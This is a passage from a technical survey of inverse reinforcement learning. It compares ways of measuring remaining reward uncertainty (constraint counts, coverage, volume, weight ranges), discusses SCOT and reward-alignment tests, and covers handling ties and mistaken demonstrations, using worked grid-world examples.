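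If the region has an interior, removing every redundant constraint leaves a list that is unique up to scaling of the normals, with one constraint per face. The original count of fifteen, by contrast, mostly reflects how many cells and moves the grid has. Removing redundant constraints also helps teaching algorithms that aim to cover every constraint. Brown and Niekum's demonstration sets were almost four times as large when they left the redundant ones in.

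### Testing whether a robot's reward is aligned

Brown and colleagues use the shortened list to test whether a robot's reward is aligned with a human's. They define a robot as aligned in a given environment if every policy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the human's reward. A robot can be misaligned even if its weights lie in the behavioural equivalence class of the human's optimal policy, because that set includes the zero reward, under which the robot might do anything, and edges such as (−1, −2.539), where going through the grey cell and going round it are equally good.

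The test therefore uses strict inequalities. For every state s, every action a that is optimal for the human and every action b that is not, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0,

where μ holds the expected feature counts under the human's optimal policy. Brown and colleagues stack these differences as the rows of a matrix Δ, so the whole test is Δw′ > 0. Redundant rows can still go, because a non-negative combination of positive numbers is positive as long as at least one coefficient isn't zero. The tester computes Δ once and can use it for any number of robots, without having to work out what each of them would do.

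If the human's weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −3), the test is w0 < 0 and w1 < 2.539·w0. A robot with weights (−1, −2) fails, and one with (−1, −300) passes.

Passing the test guarantees alignment if the robot reports its weights truthfully, acts optimally for them and uses the same features as the human. An aligned robot can still fail. Suppose the human likes two destinations equally and dislikes wandering. A robot that likes the first destination best but prefers wandering to the second is aligned, because it always goes to the first. It fails because Δ also includes the comparison between the second destination and wandering.

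If the robot can't report its weights, the tester can ask for the reward in at most k suitably chosen states and solve for w′. The tester can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. Each answer gives a strict inequality of the same form, so removing redundant constraints reduces the number of questions. One of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds is an island where the reward is 50 at the goal, −1 per step on white ground and −50 in water. Two questions are enough to verify a robot in this world. One checks that it would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other checks that it prefers white cells to water.

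Brown and colleagues also tried asking only for the robot's action in each state whose constraint remained on the list. On random grid worlds, this test was short and usually accurate, but misaligned robots sometimes passed, whereas the tests based on weights and preferences had no errors. An action gives less information than a weight vector does. For example, in the six-cell grid, a robot with zero reward that moves at random has a one in 16 chance of answering two action questions correctly, but it always fails the weight test, Δw′ > 0.

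In a driving simulation, the human's reward was unknown and had to be inferred from answers about pairs of trajectories. With simulated humans, one test classified every reward function correctly using only six of the original 100 questions. Brown and colleagues counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the six answers predicted many others. In a small pilot using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. The correct labels were less certain in the pilot because the researchers assigned them by judging whether a trajectory looked reasonable.

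A robot that passes in one environment can fail in another. The robot with weights (−1, −300) is aligned in the six-cell grid. But in the layout where the detour has two more white cells, a human with weights (−1, −3) would cut through the grey cell and the robot would not.

Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward. In each, the robot can stay put or take a gamble that leads to either the human's favourite state or their least favourite. The tester sets the odds so that an aligned robot should always stay put in the first environment and always gamble in the second. If the robot does both, its reward for each state must lie within a narrow range around the human's, once both rewards are put on the same scale. The tester needs only two queries, but each must reveal the robot's choice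 in every state, and the tester must be able to build environments with any transition probabilities.

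## Can counting constraints replace measuring volume?

Removing redundant constraints leaves a short list that defines the feasible region exactly. The number of constraints on that list is not a reliable measure of the remaining uncertainty, although counting them is simpler than estimating volume because it needs no samples, random walk or bounding set.

The simplest measure is the raw number of inequalities that the demonstrations produce. Another is the number of non-redundant constraints, which equals the number of faces if the region has an interior. Constraint coverage is the share of a target list of constraints that the demonstrations produce. In the six-cell grid, the target could be the full policy's two non-redundant constraints or all four of its distinct constraints (w0 ≤ 0 and the three upper limits on w1).

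| Demonstrations | Inequalities | Faces | Coverage of the two | Coverage of the four | Share of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, from bottom left | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.500 |
| Left, from the grey cell | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 0.234 |
| Whole bottom row | 9 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 0.125 |
| Grey cell and bottom row | 12 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.125 |
| Down, from top right (one step) | 3 | 2 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.060 |
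| Whole trajectory from top right | 12 | 2 | 2/2 | 3/4 | 0.060 |
| Full policy | 15 | 2 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 0.060 |

The number of inequalities is nearly useless for comparing demonstrations. Three inequalities can leave half the disc, or as little of it as the full policy's fifteen leave. The number of faces is no better, since it is two in every row but the first. The bottom row and the full policy both leave wedges with two faces, but one wedge is about half the size of the other.

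The number of non-redundant constraints covered doesn't track the volume either, because rows that cover one of the two have volume shares from 0.125 to 0.5. But every row that covers both has the same region as the full policy.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum turned this last property into a teaching algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT). The teacher knows the true weights and how the environment works, and proceeds as follows:

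1. Find the optimal policy and compute its expected feature counts.
2. Write down the constraint for every state and every rejected action, scaling each normal vector to length 1.
3. Remove duplicates and redundant constraints. The rest form the target list.
4. From each possible starting state, follow the policy for a fixed number of steps and note which constraints the trajectory produces. If the policy picks at random between equally good actions, do this several times per state.
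5. Choose the trajectory that produces the most target constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none remain.

In the six-cell grid, trajectories from four of the five possible starting cells cover only w0 ≤ 0. The trajectory from the top-right cell covers both target constraints, so the algorithm picks it and stops.

Full coverage reproduces the policy's region exactly. Every demonstration follows the policy, so its constraints are all among the policy's constraints, and the demonstrations' region can't be smaller than the behavioural equivalence class. Once the demonstrations have produced every non-redundant constraint, their region can't be larger either. The proof needs no bounding set and doesn't depend on the units of the features. Multiplying the grey feature by 10 changes every volume in the table except the first, but it doesn't change which constraints are redundant or which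 trajectory produces each one. A teacher who counts constraints therefore makes the same choices in any units, unlike one who minimises volume.

*On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2024) proves that full coverage is also necessary in a closely related problem. The learners in this problem copy the demonstrator's actions directly instead of inferring a reward and planning with it. Each learner scores an action as w·φ(s,a), so a demonstrated action again gives one inequality for each rejected action. A set of demonstrations teaches the policy to every learner that fits the data if and only if the set covers every non-redundant constraint.

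One example is a game on a board with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two well-chosen ones are enough to teach the rule. This is because the learner uses only two features, so the region has two faces.

Brown and Niekum also state that SCOT always terminates, but their proof assumes that the teacher can demonstrate every optimal action. If demonstrations in the six-cell grid could start only in the bottom row, no trajectory would pass through the top-right cell, so the constraint w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 would stay uncovered and the published loop would run forever. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their restatement of SCOT by targeting only the constraints that the possible demonstrations produce. Covering that whole list gives the smallest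 region those demonstrations can produce, which may be larger than the behavioural equivalence class.

### The test on 9 × 9 grids

Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with Cakmak and Lopes's greedy volume algorithm on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was one action in one cell. The volume algorithm estimated volume by plain Monte Carlo and stopped when no further demonstration lowered the estimate. A Bayesian IRL learner then inferred a reward from each set of demonstrations. Policy loss is the return lost, under the true reward, by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

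| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
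| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

SCOT finished in under a second, and its demonstrations led to almost no loss. The volume algorithm took more than 10,000 times as long with ten million samples and still left a loss of 0.555.

Random pairs, shown in the last row, led to far less loss than any of the volume runs because there were about twice as many of them as in the best volume run. Most of the volume algorithm's loss therefore seems to come from stopping too early rather than choosing badly. Comparing SCOT with random pairs is a better test of how well SCOT chooses, because the two sets are almost the same size. SCOT reduces the share of wrong actions from 10.1% with random pairs to 0.7%.

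When the redundant constraints stay on the list, SCOT chooses extra demonstrations that don't improve the result. In the six-cell grid, for example, the one-step demonstration "down" from the top right covers both non-redundant constraints. Covering all four distinct constraints takes two more demonstrations, one from the bottom-middle cell and one from the grey cell, and neither shrinks the region.

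This test can't show how much of the early stopping was due to sampling error. The teacher's policy chose at random between equally good actions, and demonstrating two such actions in the same cell reduces the volume to zero, however many samples the program draws. But the volume algorithm chose more pairs when it had more samples, so having too few samples probably caused at least some of the early stopping.

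### The test without ties

Brown and Niekum ran a second test with a deterministic policy, which never demonstrates two tied actions in the same state. They used 6 × 6 grids, trajectories of six steps and a million samples. They varied the number of features and averaged the results over 30 runs. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the volume algorithm's sets levelled off and even shrank slightly. From ten features on, the volume algorithm's sets were consistently too small. It needed nearly a thousand times as much computation as SCOT.

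Running out of samples would explain this pattern. If demonstrations determine only the signs of ten weights, about 980 of a million points sampled from the cube remain. If they also determine the order of the weights by size, the remaining region is one part in 3.7 billion of the cube, and almost certainly none of the million points will fall inside it. Once no points are left, no demonstration can lower the estimate, so the algorithm stops.

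Even so, both tests are limited to plain Monte Carlo, and a teacher who used hit-and-run sampling could replace the lost points and continue. The second test also compares only the number of demonstrations and the running time, not the policy loss.

### How far can the greedy set be from the smallest one?

SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily, so it may use more than necessary. Brown and Niekum state that it is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Taken literally, this would make the greedy set smaller than the smallest possible set. They may have meant that SCOT uses at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum, but that isn't true in general either.

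Suppose the target list has 30 constraints in two groups of 15, and two demonstrations each cover one group. Four other demonstrations cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints without overlapping, with half from each group. The greedy algorithm first picks the demonstration that covers 16, since 16 is more than 15. Seven constraints are then left in each group, so it picks the demonstrations that cover 8, 4 and 2, in that order. It uses four demonstrations when two would be enough. In a list of 2,046 constraints built the same way, it uses ten instead of two.

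For any such list, a designer can build an environment that produces it. For each demonstration, the designer adds a cell with one safe move, which leads to a cell where every feature is zero and the agent stays forever. For each constraint n·w ≥ 0 that the demonstration should cover, the designer adds another move from the same starting cell to a cell with features −n, where the agent also stays forever. The safe move is optimal exactly when n·w ≥ 0 for all of those constraints.

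The factor of 1 − 1/e applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed. The greedy algorithm then covers at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of that size. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes this problem from finding the smallest set that reaches a given value. When the goal is the smallest set that covers every constraint, the guarantee instead limits how much larger the greedy set can be than the smallest possible one.

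Wolsey proved the classical limit in 1982. As *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) explains, the greedy set is at most 1 + ln Q times as large as the smallest one, where Q is the number of constraints to cover. For 30 constraints, that is a factor of 4.4. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor much below ln Q. (Brown and Niekum cite Wolsey's paper, but for the other factor.)

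The logarithm comes from the same argument that limited the greedy volume algorithm. If m demonstrations can cover the list, each greedy choice leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the remaining constraints. After about m·ln Q choices, fewer than one constraint is left. Since the count is a whole number, it must be zero, whereas a volume can keep shrinking without reaching its minimum.

The 63% figure is correct for a weaker claim. If m demonstrations could cover the whole list, the first m greedy choices cover at least 63% of it. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013) proves a similar guarantee for the general problem, using a set only slightly larger than the smallest one, and notes that no constant factor is possible for covering everything. But a teacher who stops at 63% loses exactness, which was the appeal of coverage.

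The greedy set may be much closer to the smallest one than 1 + ln Q suggests. Bharti and colleagues point out that a one-step demonstration covers at most one constraint per rejected action, so their limit grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, not with the length of the list. With four moves, each demonstration covers at most three constraints, and the classical analysis gives a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The smallest covers on the 9 × 9 grids must therefore average at least 17.16/1.83, or about 9.4 pairs, so the 8.45 pairs chosen with ten million samples can't have covered the whole list on every grid.

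Finding the smallest set exactly is much harder. Bharti and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard when there are more than two actions. With two actions, each demonstration covers at most one constraint, so there is nothing to optimise. Their proof concerns learners that copy actions, but the result also holds for rewards, because an environment can give each action its own permanent cell with that action's features.

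Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for active learning, in which the learner chooses the states where it receives demonstrations. On 100 random 10 × 10 grids, querying the state with the most uncertain action ended up no better than querying at random, while a method based on the risk of a large policy loss came close to SCOT. Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as giving an approximate lower bound on the number of queries. However, SCOT's greedy set can be larger than the smallest set, so a learner could in principle need fewer queries than SCOT.

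### Coverage across many environments

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to several environments and several kinds of feedback. Their target list contains every distinct constraint that any available piece of feedback could produce in any training environment. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first chooses environments greedily until the constraints available in them cover the list. It then greedily chooses pieces of feedback within those environments until the constraints they produce cover the list. Using few environments takes priority over using few pieces of feedback.

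They tested HSCOT on 6 × 6 grids and on a small world with lava, described by four features. In each of ten runs, they generated 50 environments with the same true reward and held out ten for testing. HSCOT covered the whole list in every case, while a teacher who chose the same amount of feedback at random covered only a small fraction. HSCOT also used fewer environments, averaging 4.3 grids instead of 5.2 with demonstrations and 12.0 lava worlds instead of 15.0 with emergency stops.

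HSCOT keeps going until it has covered everything on the list, so its perfect coverage is not really an experimental finding. How far the random teacher falls short is more informative, but only if coverage is related to the remaining uncertainty. Larian and colleagues call coverage a proxy for the reduction in reward ambiguity, meaning how much the feasible region shrinks.

The proxy is right about the direction in this comparison, because a teacher who covers the whole list leaves a region that lies inside the region left by any other choice from the same feedback. How much smaller that region is depends partly on what is on the list, which Larian and colleagues build differently from the original SCOT. They describe removing only duplicates from the target list. They discard constraints implied by the others when drawing the regions for sample layouts, but mention no such step for HSCOT,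 so redundant constraints appear to stay in the list.

Coverage can then be low even when there is nothing left to learn. In the six-cell grid, a demonstration of one step down from the top right gives the same region as the full policy but covers only two of the four distinct constraints. The bottom row also covers two but leaves a region twice as large. Adding a demonstration from the grey cell to the bottom-row demonstrations raises their coverage to three quarters without changing the region. They then have higher coverage than the single step but still leave more uncertainty.

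Combining environments can make this worse. Suppose grey is five times as bad as white. The demonstrator takes the long way round in both the original grid and the layout whose detour has two more white cells. The second layout shows that grey is at least 3.786 times as bad, which makes the first layout's lower bound of 2.539 redundant, but both bounds would stay on the list. The random teacher's low coverage may therefore exaggerate the uncertainty it left.

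Scores based on different lists can't be compared either. In maps of 50 lava worlds, Larian and colleagues report an average policy loss of 0.188 when HSCOT used only emergency stops and zero for each of the other three kinds of feedback, yet coverage was complete for all four. Their definition of the list includes constraints from every kind of feedback, and emergency stops can't generally produce them all. They probably scored each kind of feedback against its own list. Full coverage would then mean that the teacher had learned everything emergency stops could reveal, which may be much less than demonstrations could.

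### Many faces, little difference

Removing redundant constraints would solve only part of the problem. A circular cone in three dimensions whose sides are 30° from its axis fills (1 − cos 30°)/2, or 0.0670, of the ball. If flat faces surround the cone like the sides of a pyramid, touching it along evenly spaced lines, none of them is redundant.

| Faces | Share of ball |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0951 |
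| 4 | 0.0804 |
| 10 | 0.0688 |
| 100 | 0.0670 |

Going from ten faces to 100 reduces the volume by less than 3%, and adding more faces can never bring it below the circular cone's share. But two constraints can leave almost no volume if their normals point in nearly opposite directions. For example, the two constraints that grey is at least 2.5 times and at most 2.6 times as bad as white leave only 0.0021 of the disc.

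Suppose the full policy's region is the pyramid with 100 faces, and two teachers each cover ten of them, a coverage of 10%. One covers every tenth face and leaves 0.0688 of the ball, within 3% of the minimum. The other covers ten neighbouring faces and leaves 0.42, because all ten constraints cut from nearly the same side.

Even near-complete coverage doesn't guarantee a small region. Suppose there are five features. The weights of three lie in the pyramid with 100 faces, and the other two are the white and grey weights, whose ratio is between 2.5 and 2.6. The combined region has 102 faces. The two groups of weights are constrained separately, so their shares multiply, giving 0.067 × 0.0021, or about 0.00014 of the ball. A teacher who covers every constraint except the upper limit of 2.6 has 99% coverage. But the remaining constraint on white and grey allows half of all directions for those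 two weights, so the region's share is 0.034, about 240 times the minimum. This factor grows without bound as the two limits move closer together.

If the policy's region has an interior, coverage below 100% of the non-redundant constraints means that the feasible region is larger than it needs to be, but it doesn't bound how much larger.

### Grading partial information

Brown and Niekum refine coverage by giving partial credit for near misses. Their learning algorithm assumes that the teacher chooses informative demonstrations, so it gives less weight to any reward for which a good teacher would have shown something more informative. To measure how informative a set of demonstrations is, the algorithm pairs each of the set's normal vectors with the closest unpaired one on the policy's list. A pair at an angle θ scores 1 − θ/π, and the algorithm divides the total by the number of constraints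 on the policy's list.

In the six-cell grid, this score ranks the demonstrations correctly, with scores of 0.50 for the step up from the bottom left, 0.83 for the step from the grey cell, 0.93 for the bottom row and 1 for the step down from the top right. But angles are a poor guide to volume when the region is thin. If the policy limits the ratio of grey to white to between 2.5 and 2.6, and the demonstrations limit it only to between 2.5 and 3, the score is above 0.99 even though the demonstrations leave a region more than four times as large as the full policy would.

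Lee and colleagues wanted to teach people gradually, starting with easy examples, so they needed to grade demonstrations by how much they reveal. They used SCOT to choose the most informative demonstrations, but for the intermediate steps they measured the area of the region of rewards consistent with each demonstration. In their delivery task, they sorted 25,600 possible demonstrations into six groups by area and presented examples from every other group, starting with the largest areas.

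The area can also be used to predict how difficult a test question will be. If many different weights lead to the same path, a person can predict the path without knowing the weights precisely, so a large area should mean an easy question. In two online studies, people's accuracy and confidence both fell as the questions became harder by this measure. However, starting with easy demonstrations had no strong effect on learning.

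## When does the estimate report too little or too much uncertainty?

Volume measures the remaining uncertainty better than the number of constraints does, but even an exact volume can make that uncertainty look too small. The volume can be zero while a weight is still completely unknown, and it can shrink because the demonstrator made a mistake.

### Ties

Suppose the demonstrator in the six-cell grid dislikes grey and white cells equally, with weights (−1, −1). From the bottom middle, going left and going up are equally good, so a demonstrator who picks between them at random will eventually show both. "Left" gives w0 − w1 ≥ 0 and "up" gives w1 − w0 ≥ 0. Together they force w0 = w1, which leaves only a ray, with zero area.

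With two features, a volume of zero is correct, because the learner knows exactly how grey compares with white. With more features, zero usually understates the uncertainty. If the grid also has red cells that no demonstration has come near, white and grey must have equal, non-positive weights, but red can have any weight. The region is then half of a plane, which has no volume in three dimensions. With k features, a single equality can leave k − 1 dimensions of uncertainty.

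Brown and Niekum illustrate the problem with a small grid that includes red and grey cells. On this grid, Cakmak and Lopes's greedy algorithm stopped with an uncertainty estimate of zero, although it had never shown a demonstration from the top-right starting cell. A learner could not determine from the demonstrations what to do in that cell or how red compares with grey. Greedy selection makes this outcome likely. Once a demonstration has passed through a cell with two equally good actions, the best next choice is always to show the other action, because doing so reduces the estimate to zero and no demonstration can reduce it further.

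(Some ties are harmless. Showing two routes of the same length that cross only white cells adds no constraint, because their expected feature counts are equal.)

A teacher could follow a deterministic policy, but the learner would then find out only that grey is no better than white. It's better to keep the equality and measure the region within the subspace where it holds.

A single linear program can find all the constraints that always hold with equality. Its variables are the weights w and a number tᵢ between 0 and 1 for each constraint, and it maximises the sum of the tᵢ subject to nᵢ·w ≥ tᵢ. The region is a cone, so if a constraint's left-hand side can be positive, scaling up w makes it at least 1. Adding one such w for each of these constraints makes all their left-hand sides at least 1 at once. At the optimum, tᵢ is therefore 0 for the constraints that always hold with equality and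 1 for the rest.

Checking only for pairs of opposite constraints would miss some implied equalities. If demonstrations show that grey is no better than white, red is no better than grey, and white is no better than red, then all three are equal, although no two of these constraints are opposites. *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* (2017) gives a similar example, in which adding two equations shows that three non-negative variables must all be zero.

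Researchers in optimisation call this repair facial reduction. It first finds the smallest face that contains the feasible set, then drops the constraints that have become redundant (*Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming*, 2022). In *PolytopeWalk*, Sun and Chen (2024) include it in a software library for sampling from polytopes. They point out that a sampler that proposes steps in five dimensions will reject every step if the region is a two-dimensional square. Hit-and-run sampling also needs the region to have an interior.

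To change coordinates, the program stacks the normals of the equalities as the rows of a matrix A and computes a QR decomposition of Aᵀ. This produces perpendicular unit vectors, and those that span the solutions of Aw = 0 become the columns of a matrix Q₂. Every remaining weight vector has the form w = Q₂v, and each remaining constraint n·w ≥ 0 becomes (Q₂ᵀn)·v ≥ 0. The number of columns in Q₂ is the remaining dimension. This change of coordinates preserves lengths, so a slice through the centre of the unit ball is a unit ball in fewer dimensions, and the usual sampling methods work again.

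In the example with red cells, the rewards consistent with the demonstrations span two of the three dimensions and fill half of the disc. If another demonstration shows that red is no better than grey, their share of the disc falls to 0.152. The ordinary volume is zero before and after, so it doesn't reflect this progress.

### Thin regions

A nearly flat region causes a milder form of the same problem. A slab of width ε has volume proportional to ε, so its volume can be as small as we like while its length stays the same.

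Suppose demonstrations in several layouts show that grey is between 2.5 and 2.6 times as bad as white but show nothing about red. The region fills only 0.0021 of the ball. If the demonstrations had instead shown that grey and red are each between 2 and 3 times as bad as white, it would fill 0.0016. The two volumes are similar, but in the first case the demonstrations don't even determine whether red is good or bad.

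Linear programs can show the difference. For each weight, one program finds the smallest value that the constraints allow and another finds the largest. The region is a cone, so we have to fix the scale first, for example by setting w0 = −1 if we know white is bad. With k features, this takes 2(k − 1) programs and no random samples.

| What demonstrations have shown | Share of ball | Grey weight | Red weight |
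|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy in the six-cell grid | 0.060 | −2.539 or lower | any |
| Grey 2.5 to 2.6 times as bad as white | 0.0021 | −2.6 to −2.5 | any |
| Grey and red each 2 to 3 times as bad | 0.0016 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −2 |
| Grey and white tied | 0 | −1 | any |

The ranges need no bounding set and handle ties without special treatment. They also show that the full policy sets no lower limit on the grey weight, which is easy to miss when looking at a share of 0.060.

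However, the ranges can overstate the uncertainty when a region is thin in a diagonal direction. Suppose every informative route crosses one grey cell and one red cell, and the demonstrations limit the sum of their weights to between −6 and −5.9. If neither colour is rewarding, each weight can lie anywhere from −6 to 0, even though their sum is known to within 0.1. Two more linear programs, which minimise and maximise the sum, would give this narrow range. The same method works for any other weighted sum u·w.

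Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, study how to shrink a region in every direction. Their learner repeatedly guesses the value of u·θ, where θ is a fixed unknown vector and u changes each time, and is told only whether each guess was too high. They draw a long, thin rectangle of possible values for θ and two cuts that each remove half of it. Halving its length helps with future guesses, but halving its width is useless because guesses in that direction are already precise enough.

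A teacher who minimises volume has the same problem. If grey is already known to be 2.5 to 2.6 times as bad as white, one demonstration might narrow this range to between 2.5 and 2.55, while another might show that red isn't rewarding. Each removes about half of the volume, so the teacher has almost no reason to prefer the second.

Lobel and colleagues solve this by measuring volume only in directions where the region is still wide. In d dimensions, their algorithm makes on the order of d·log(d/ε) guesses that are wrong by more than ε. An algorithm that always cuts through the region's centre of gravity, without tracking widths, can make on the order of d²·log(1/(ε√d)) such guesses.

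### Mistaken demonstrations

So far, the true weights have always been inside the region. A single mistake by the demonstrator can exclude them.

Suppose the true weights are (−1, −3) and the learner has seen the bottom-row trajectory, which leaves 0.125 of the disc. From the top right, the demonstrator should go down but steps left onto the grey cell by mistake. The learner concludes that w1 ≥ 2.539·w0, meaning that grey is at most 2.539 times as bad as white. This reduces the remaining share to 0.065 and excludes the true weights. The correct action would have left 0.060, so the volume is almost the same after the mistake as it would have been after the correct action.

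If the demonstrator takes an action that is strictly worse than another under the true weights, the resulting constraint excludes those weights from the polytope, provided that the expected feature counts are correct. More demonstrations can't bring them back, because they only add constraints. If the demonstrator makes mistakes independently in 5% of actions, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 actions is 64%. As the learner collects more data, the volume falls and the true weights become more likely to be outside the polytope.

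If the demonstrator later starts from the top right again and correctly goes down, the two constraints force w1 = 2.539·w0, so the learner would mistake the demonstrator's inconsistency for a tie.

Other combinations rule out everything except the zero reward, w = (0, 0). For example, a mistaken step up from the bottom middle implies that grey is no worse than white, while the correct step down from the top right implies that white isn't rewarding and grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white.

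An estimate of zero can mean a tie, a contradiction, or too few samples. Counting the region's dimensions helps to tell these apart. A region with all k dimensions has some volume, even if sampling missed it, and a region with none contains only the zero reward. A region with between 1 and k − 1 dimensions satisfies at least one equality, which may come from a real tie or a mistake.

### Errors in the feature counts

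Even perfect demonstrations can produce wrong constraints if the learner has to estimate the expected feature counts from data, because estimation errors tilt the planes that bound the region.

Tilting matters most when the region is thin. Suppose the correct limits put grey between 2.5 and 2.6 times as bad as white. If estimation error moves each limit 2% towards the other, the lower limit becomes 2.55 and the upper one 2.548, so only the zero reward satisfies both. If it moves each limit 2% away from the other, the region is about twice as wide as it should be.

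*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) divides problems into three groups. In the first, only the zero reward makes the policy optimal. In the second, other rewards do too, but each makes at least one rejected action as good as the demonstrated one. In the third, some reward makes every demonstrated action strictly better than its alternatives. Even a tiny estimation error can move a problem from the second group into either of the others, so no finite amount of data is guaranteed to be enough.

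For the third group, they define a margin β as the largest amount by which every inequality can hold at once for a reward whose absolute values sum to 1. Their method picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy every estimated inequality by at least 1. They prove that this reward satisfies all the true constraints if each entry of the estimated normals is within β/2 of its true value.

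The same argument also applies to feature weights. In the six-cell grid, the full policy has a margin of 0.156, reached when grey is 3.195 times as bad as white. Each entry can therefore be wrong by up to 0.078, about 2% of the largest feature count in the grid.

The guarantee covers only the chosen reward, which lies well away from the faces, not the volume of the region. The number of samples needed grows with 1/β², so halving the margin β requires about four times as much data. In the continuous-state experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), the margin also strongly affected how many samples were needed.

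### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

Adding slack variables is one way to tolerate mistakes, because it lets some constraints fail. Each inequality becomes nᵢ·w ≥ 1 − ξᵢ with ξᵢ ≥ 0, and the learner minimises the total slack. Komanduru and Honorio's method is the strict version, in which every ξᵢ is zero.

Allowing slack in the constraints makes the estimate depend on how often the demonstrator makes each choice. If the demonstrator goes down from the top right nine times and left once, the hard constraints force a tie between the two actions. With the white weight fixed at −1, minimising the total slack gives a grey weight of −3.539, so the nine correct choices outweigh the mistake. But this produces a single reward and doesn't measure its uncertainty. Accepting every reward whose total violation of the original inequalities stays below a fixed limit gives a region again, but the region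 isn't a cone. Very small weights violate any inequality only slightly, so the volume fraction depends on the size of the bounding set.

Bayesian IRL instead gives every action some probability. In the version that Brown and Niekum use, the probability of action a in state s is

exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s,b)),

where a larger α means a more reliable demonstrator. This is called a softmax likelihood.

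Suppose the demonstrator mistakenly steps left from the top right, with α = 10. This step has a probability of 1.5% under the true weights (−1, −3) and 99% under (−1, −2), for which it is the best action. The mistake therefore favours the wrong weights by a factor of 64. One correct step down favours the true weights by a factor of 127, more than offsetting the mistake. With α = 100, the value in Brown and Niekum's experiments, the mistake has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ under the true weights, so it counts against them almost as strongly as it would under a hard constraint.

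The softmax model assumes that costly mistakes are rare. It can fail if demonstrators make the same mistake repeatedly because they don't know any better. Kim and colleagues keep a feasible region but allow for such demonstrators by assigning each one a bound ε on how much return they lose under the true reward. Let d be the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends on each state-action pair. A reward r is feasible if there are numbers v(s) such that

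(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r·d ≤ ε and v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every s and a.

The second condition ensures that v is at least the optimal value in every state, so the first limits the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrator's. All the conditions are linear in r and v, and the joint feasible region is the intersection of the individual demonstrators' regions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one can shrink the region considerably, but Kim and colleagues don't need an optimal demonstrator.

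Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, a standard likelihood method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

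The guarantees assume that the bounds don't exclude the true reward. In the six-cell grid, with white fixed at −1, a bound of ε on the mistaken trajectory's loss allows grey to be up to 2.539 + ε/0.9 times as bad as white. Grey is actually 3 times as bad, and the actual loss is 0.415. A bound of 0.5 therefore includes the true reward because it allows values up to 3.09, but a bound of 0.3 excludes it because it only allows values up to 2.87. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance and how badly the constraints fail. For larger problems, they replace the hard constraints with penalties on the square of each violation.

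Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give each reward a score instead of classifying it as feasible or not. The score is the return the demonstrator would lose under that reward, so feasible rewards score zero. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake. One reward values the muffin at 0.99 and the cake at 1, and another values them at 0 and 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, but their scores are 0.01 and 1. Accepting every reward with a score up to a threshold Δ enlarges the feasible set to include rewards under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

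One of their proofs shows that changing the demonstrator's action in one state can shrink the original set to a single weight. The example has S possible starting states and two actions, and its only feature marks the first action. Any non-negative weight is feasible if the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, but only zero is feasible if the demonstrator takes the second action in just one state. That change raises the score of a weight of 1 only from 0 to 1/S.

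The region of rewards with a score up to Δ is convex because the best return is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so hit-and-run can sample from it. Lazzati and colleagues also consider demonstrators whose loss is known to lie between L and U. An L above zero excludes the zero reward, but it can also split the region into separate pieces, which makes sampling harder.

Slack, softmax and bounds on loss all require an assumption about how reliable the demonstrator is, and the measured uncertainty depends on that assumption.

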